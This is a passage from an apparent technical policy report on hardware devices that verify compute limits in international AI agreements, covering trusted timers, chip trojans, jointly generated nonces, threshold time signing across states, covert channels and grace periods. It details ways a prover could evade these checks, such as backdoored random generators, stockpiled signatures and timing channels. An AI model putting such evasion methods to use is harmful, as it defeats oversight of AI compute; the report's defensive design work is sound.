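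The readings come from a hardware timer called mtime, which counts at a constant rate from the last restart. Any firmware with the highest privileges could normally overwrite mtime, so Keyfort lets only its own trusted firmware access it.

Wilde and colleagues consider an attacker who owns the car and has physical control of the device, but they assume that the hardware is sound. The oscillator behind mtime is therefore part of the trusted base, although it isn't counted in the 50 lines of code. If a prover replaced the crystal with a slower signal, the code would run correctly but record too little computing.

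The timer doesn't supply a date, and the running total is held in memory that is erased at a restart. A program that needs the total to survive has to save it, and then needs some of the 160 lines to prevent the owner from restoring an old copy. Those lines depend on a memory chip that resists such rollback. The figures also leave out the code for setting up encrypted connections, although a signed time message doesn't need to be secret.

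Keyfort shows that timekeeping software can be small enough for both states to read in an afternoon, but the hardware it runs on is much harder to check.

### Why a small circuit can be hard to certify

Reading a circuit's design doesn't show whether the finished chip matches it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to attack a chip between its design and the end of manufacturing, and ways to detect the attacks. Cankaya and colleagues cite this survey for their warning about altered transistors and swapped dies, and for another route of attack, a flaw in a circuit design bought from another company.

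Suppose a signature checker works correctly except that it accepts any message containing one secret 64-bit pattern. An inspector who tested a billion patterns a second would need about 585 years to try every possible pattern. The extra circuit could be tiny, and the checker would pass every ordinary test.

Because no single technique is enough, Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of check, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. They also propose having neutral authorities carry out the checks, and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets. A small timekeeping circuit helps because it lets inspectors spend more effort on each part, but they still have to examine the manufacturing process as well as the design.

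Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot, and a saboteur at the factory can't know exactly where each function will go. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor might be able to sabotage the chip.

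Majority voting suits signature checks, because all sound processors give the same answer. It suits clocks less well, because sound clocks differ slightly, so the vote has to allow small differences, and a tampered clock can be wrong by that much without being detected. It doesn't work at all for random numbers, because two sound generators almost never produce the same number.

### Are analogue clock parts harder to check?

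An oscillator is an analogue circuit, so its signals vary continuously instead of switching between 0 and 1. *Analog Pin Directionality as an Exfiltration Attack Surface in Mixed-Signal ICs* (Ranganatham, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes exhaustive testing much less practical. Manufacturers usually test whether an analogue circuit meets its specification, and a small malicious change may look like normal variation between chips.

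Researchers built a hidden circuit into a real chip that reads a person's pulse with light. The circuit took up less than 0.001 per cent of the area of a typical chip of this kind and sent data out through a pin meant only for input. It disturbed the pulse signal by at most 5.9 per cent, while normal differences in manufacturing and temperature could change the signal at that pin by 34.3 per cent. Noise in the chip's ordinary output rose by less than one per cent.

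Nobody in that experiment tampered with a clock. A clock is easier to test in one respect, because an inspector can compare its rate with a good reference for weeks and detect any steady error. The danger is a flaw that stays inactive during the test. *A Survey and Perspective on Artificial Intelligence for Security-Aware Electronic Design Automation* (2022) describes analogue triggers made from capacitors, which digital tests don't detect, though it adds that a purely analogue attack is hard to design. It also says that analogue chips are easy to reverse-engineer because their transistors are few and large. The survey mentions this as a help to counterfeiters, but it should help inspectors too.

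So an oscillator may not always be harder to certify than a digital block. The size of the smallest flaw the inspector has to rule out matters more for the three designs. In a calendar clock, even an error of one per cent amounts to nearly a day over a 90-day licence. If a timer with a ten-second limit runs at half speed, it accepts messages up to 20 seconds late, which is harmless. The same fault would let the chip run for two hours between messages instead of one, but inspectors could find such a large error fairly easily.

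The allowance design has no timekeeping oscillator, but its random number generator probably still has an analogue part, because these generators usually measure electrical noise or small irregularities in an oscillator's signal. A manufacturer could replace that part with a circuit that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The output would pass statistical tests, but a prover that knew the key could predict every nonce.

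A prover that knew the device's nonces in advance could defeat even an accurate timer. On 3 March, it could get a signature for a nonce that the device won't generate until June, then deliver the March message within a second of the device's request in June. With the allowance design, it could stockpile permissions in the same way.

A defence is to combine numbers from two sources. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol for random values in their gateway, and a verification device could make its nonces in a similar way:

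1. The prover and the verifier each provide a generator, which picks a random number.
2. Each generator sends the other a commitment to its number.
3. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit. The result has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ.

The result is unpredictable if either number was random and secret. The commitments prevent either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's to produce a particular result. The verifier now has to trust only its own generator, which it can build itself but still has to protect in the prover's building.

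If the agreement needs only rate limits and licence expiry, the allowance design requires the least trust in the device. A limit on data transfer speed would still need a timer.

### How the signer could cheat

The timer and allowance designs require less trust in the device but more in whoever signs the time. If the verifier is the only signer, the prover has good reason to worry. This report derives the attacks and remedies below, which the sources on verification hardware don't work out.

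A dishonest signer could date a message 1 July when the real date is 3 March. A licence that should last until 30 June would then expire at once. However, the prover could keep the signed message as evidence and immediately send a hash of it to a neutral time-stamping service, to prove that a message dated July had existed in March.

Refusing to sign leaves much less evidence, because the signer can say it never received the request and the prover can't easily show otherwise. With hourly allowances, a refusal would stop every AI chip that depended on that signer within an hour of full-speed computing.

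A compromised device might also send the verifier secrets encrypted to look like random nonces. At one 32-byte nonce an hour, 10,000 chips could leak about 7.7 megabytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 350 years, but a single nonce could contain a whole encryption key.

A signer could also send instructions to a hidden circuit in the device through the timing of its replies. If the device could distinguish 1,000 different delays, each reply would carry about ten bits. Many signature schemes also let the signer choose a random value, which could carry more hidden bits.

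Jointly generated nonces prevent the leak as long as the prover keeps its own number secret from the signer. A signer that knew this number could recover the device's number from the nonce. A generator could still fake failures to avoid unwanted results, but repeated failures would look suspicious. The scheme requires extra hardware and a few more messages inside the data centre.

The prover could hold each reply until the next whole second to remove signals from the timing. This delays an exchange by up to a second, which a ten-second limit allows. The agreement could also require a signature scheme with only one valid signature for each message.

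### Three signatures out of five

Using several signers makes it harder for one of them to cheat. Suppose an agreement names five signers, and the device accepts a time only if a required number of them sign it. The table shows how that number affects the two kinds of misuse.

| Signatures required | Signers that can lie without fooling the device | Signers that can refuse without stopping it |
|---|---|---|
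| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

A scheme with n signers and a threshold of k can tolerate up to k − 1 signers lying and up to n − k refusing to sign. These limits add up to n − 1, so for a given number of signers, raising the threshold gives more protection against lies but less against refusals.

The signers' clocks won't agree exactly, but taking the middle date would be unsafe. Suppose three honest signers give noon on 3 March and two dishonest ones give noon on 1 July. The prover controls the network, so it could deliver one honest message and both false ones. The middle date would then be 1 July, and a device with a rate limit might grant 120 days of extra credit. A safer rule is to require messages from three signers whose times are within a minute of one another. Since only two signers are dishonest, at least one of the three must be honest, so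 the time can be wrong by no more than a minute plus any delay.

The device could store five public keys and check three signatures. With threshold cryptography, the signers could instead produce one joint signature that is valid only if three of them take part. This makes the device simpler but complicates how the signers create and replace their shares of the key.

Counting signers can be misleading, because some may obey the same government. For example, the United States and China might each have two signers and a neutral country one, with any three signatures enough to certify the time. Either state could then falsify the time with the neutral signer's help, or halt the other's devices if the neutral signer joined it in refusing to sign. If each state had one signer and three different neutral countries had one each, a state would need to win over two neutral signers to do either. The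 neutral signers would also have to use different software, or a single bug might compromise all three.

Two rival states can't solve the problem without outsiders. If a device needs only its own state's signature, the prover can sign a false time for its own devices. If the device needs both states' signatures, neither state can lie alone, but the verifier can halt the prover's devices by refusing to sign. Adding more signers from the same two states doesn't help. Requiring both signatures may still be acceptable if the states depend on each other about equally, because each could retaliate if the other refused.

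The threshold for approving firmware updates has to be at least as strict as the one for signing the time, because anyone who can replace the firmware can also remove its time checks. Five carefully chosen time signers would achieve little if one company could issue updates alone. Petrie and Aarne want the device to accept an update only when enough named stakeholders have approved it.

### Making it hard to single out a rival

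A signer could publish a signed time every hour for everyone to use. It then couldn't refuse the prover without withholding the time from the rest of the world, because anyone could pass the message on. But a public message doesn't contain the device's nonce, so the prover could save it for later. If the device forgot its last accepted time at a restart, the prover could also reuse old messages. The device would therefore need permanent protected memory, which the allowance design otherwise avoids. Even with that memory, the prover could save up unused messages, so published times can enforce a limit on total computing but not a strict weekly limit.

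Pooling requests would avoid this weakness. Each minute, a neutral relay could collect nonces from devices in every participating country, hash them together and request one signature on the whole batch. A device could confirm that a batch of a million nonces included its own by calculating about 20 hashes. The signer would see only the combined hash, so it couldn't halt the rival's devices without halting its own. The relay could still leave out one country's requests, so the agreement might need several relays.

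Pre-issued allowances protect the prover in another way. If every chip holds enough permission to run for 30 days, a refusal takes effect slowly and the prover has time to object. But a prover that has broken the agreement could use the same reserve, as it could with stockpiled licences. In 30 days, 100,000 chips each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish two training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

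### Stop or continue when messages fail?

Messages can fail because a cable breaks, the prover deliberately blocks them or the signer refuses to sign. The device cannot distinguish between these causes. When its current permission runs out, the device can either stop or continue for a grace period.

| Event | If the device stops | If it continues for a day |
|---|---|---|
| A cable fails | The prover loses computing until somebody repairs it | The prover loses nothing if the repair takes less than a day |
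| The prover blocks messages after its licence ends | It can use only its current permission | It gets an extra day of computing |
| The verifier refuses to sign during a crisis | The prover's AI services stop within about an hour | Both states have a day to negotiate |
| A war cuts the connection | The verifier keeps control until the prover breaks the device | The prover gains a day of computing |

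Stopping can be expensive for an honest operator. If 100,000 chips stand idle for a day, the operator loses 2.4 million chip-hours, worth $4.8 million at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour. Hospitals or power companies that use the data centre could suffer more serious harm. Spare connections would make accidental failures rarer but wouldn't help against a refusal.

The prover controls the cable, so the verifier has to assume that the prover will use any grace period deliberately. A day's grace therefore amounts to an extra day's allowance. If the grace period restarts after each successful message, the prover can claim it repeatedly. An agreement could limit it to, say, three days a year in total, but the device would then need permanent memory to record how much the prover had used. A device without a timer would also have to measure the grace period in operations instead of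 hours.

In a political crisis, the option to halt a rival's data centres could be destabilising. A state that expected to be refused a licence renewal might prepare to break its devices or keep some chips outside the agreement. A long grace period would reduce that fear, but it would also give a head start to a state that wanted to leave the agreement.

Slowing the chip during the grace period would be a compromise. With throttling like that in Ma and colleagues' simulation, the device could run the chip at a fifth of its normal speed, so one day's allowance would last five days. The operator could keep its most important services running while it repaired the connection or found another signer, and the prover would gain no more than one day's computing. In a longer dispute, the agreement could let the neutral signers extend the reduced service a week at a time without the verifier's consent.
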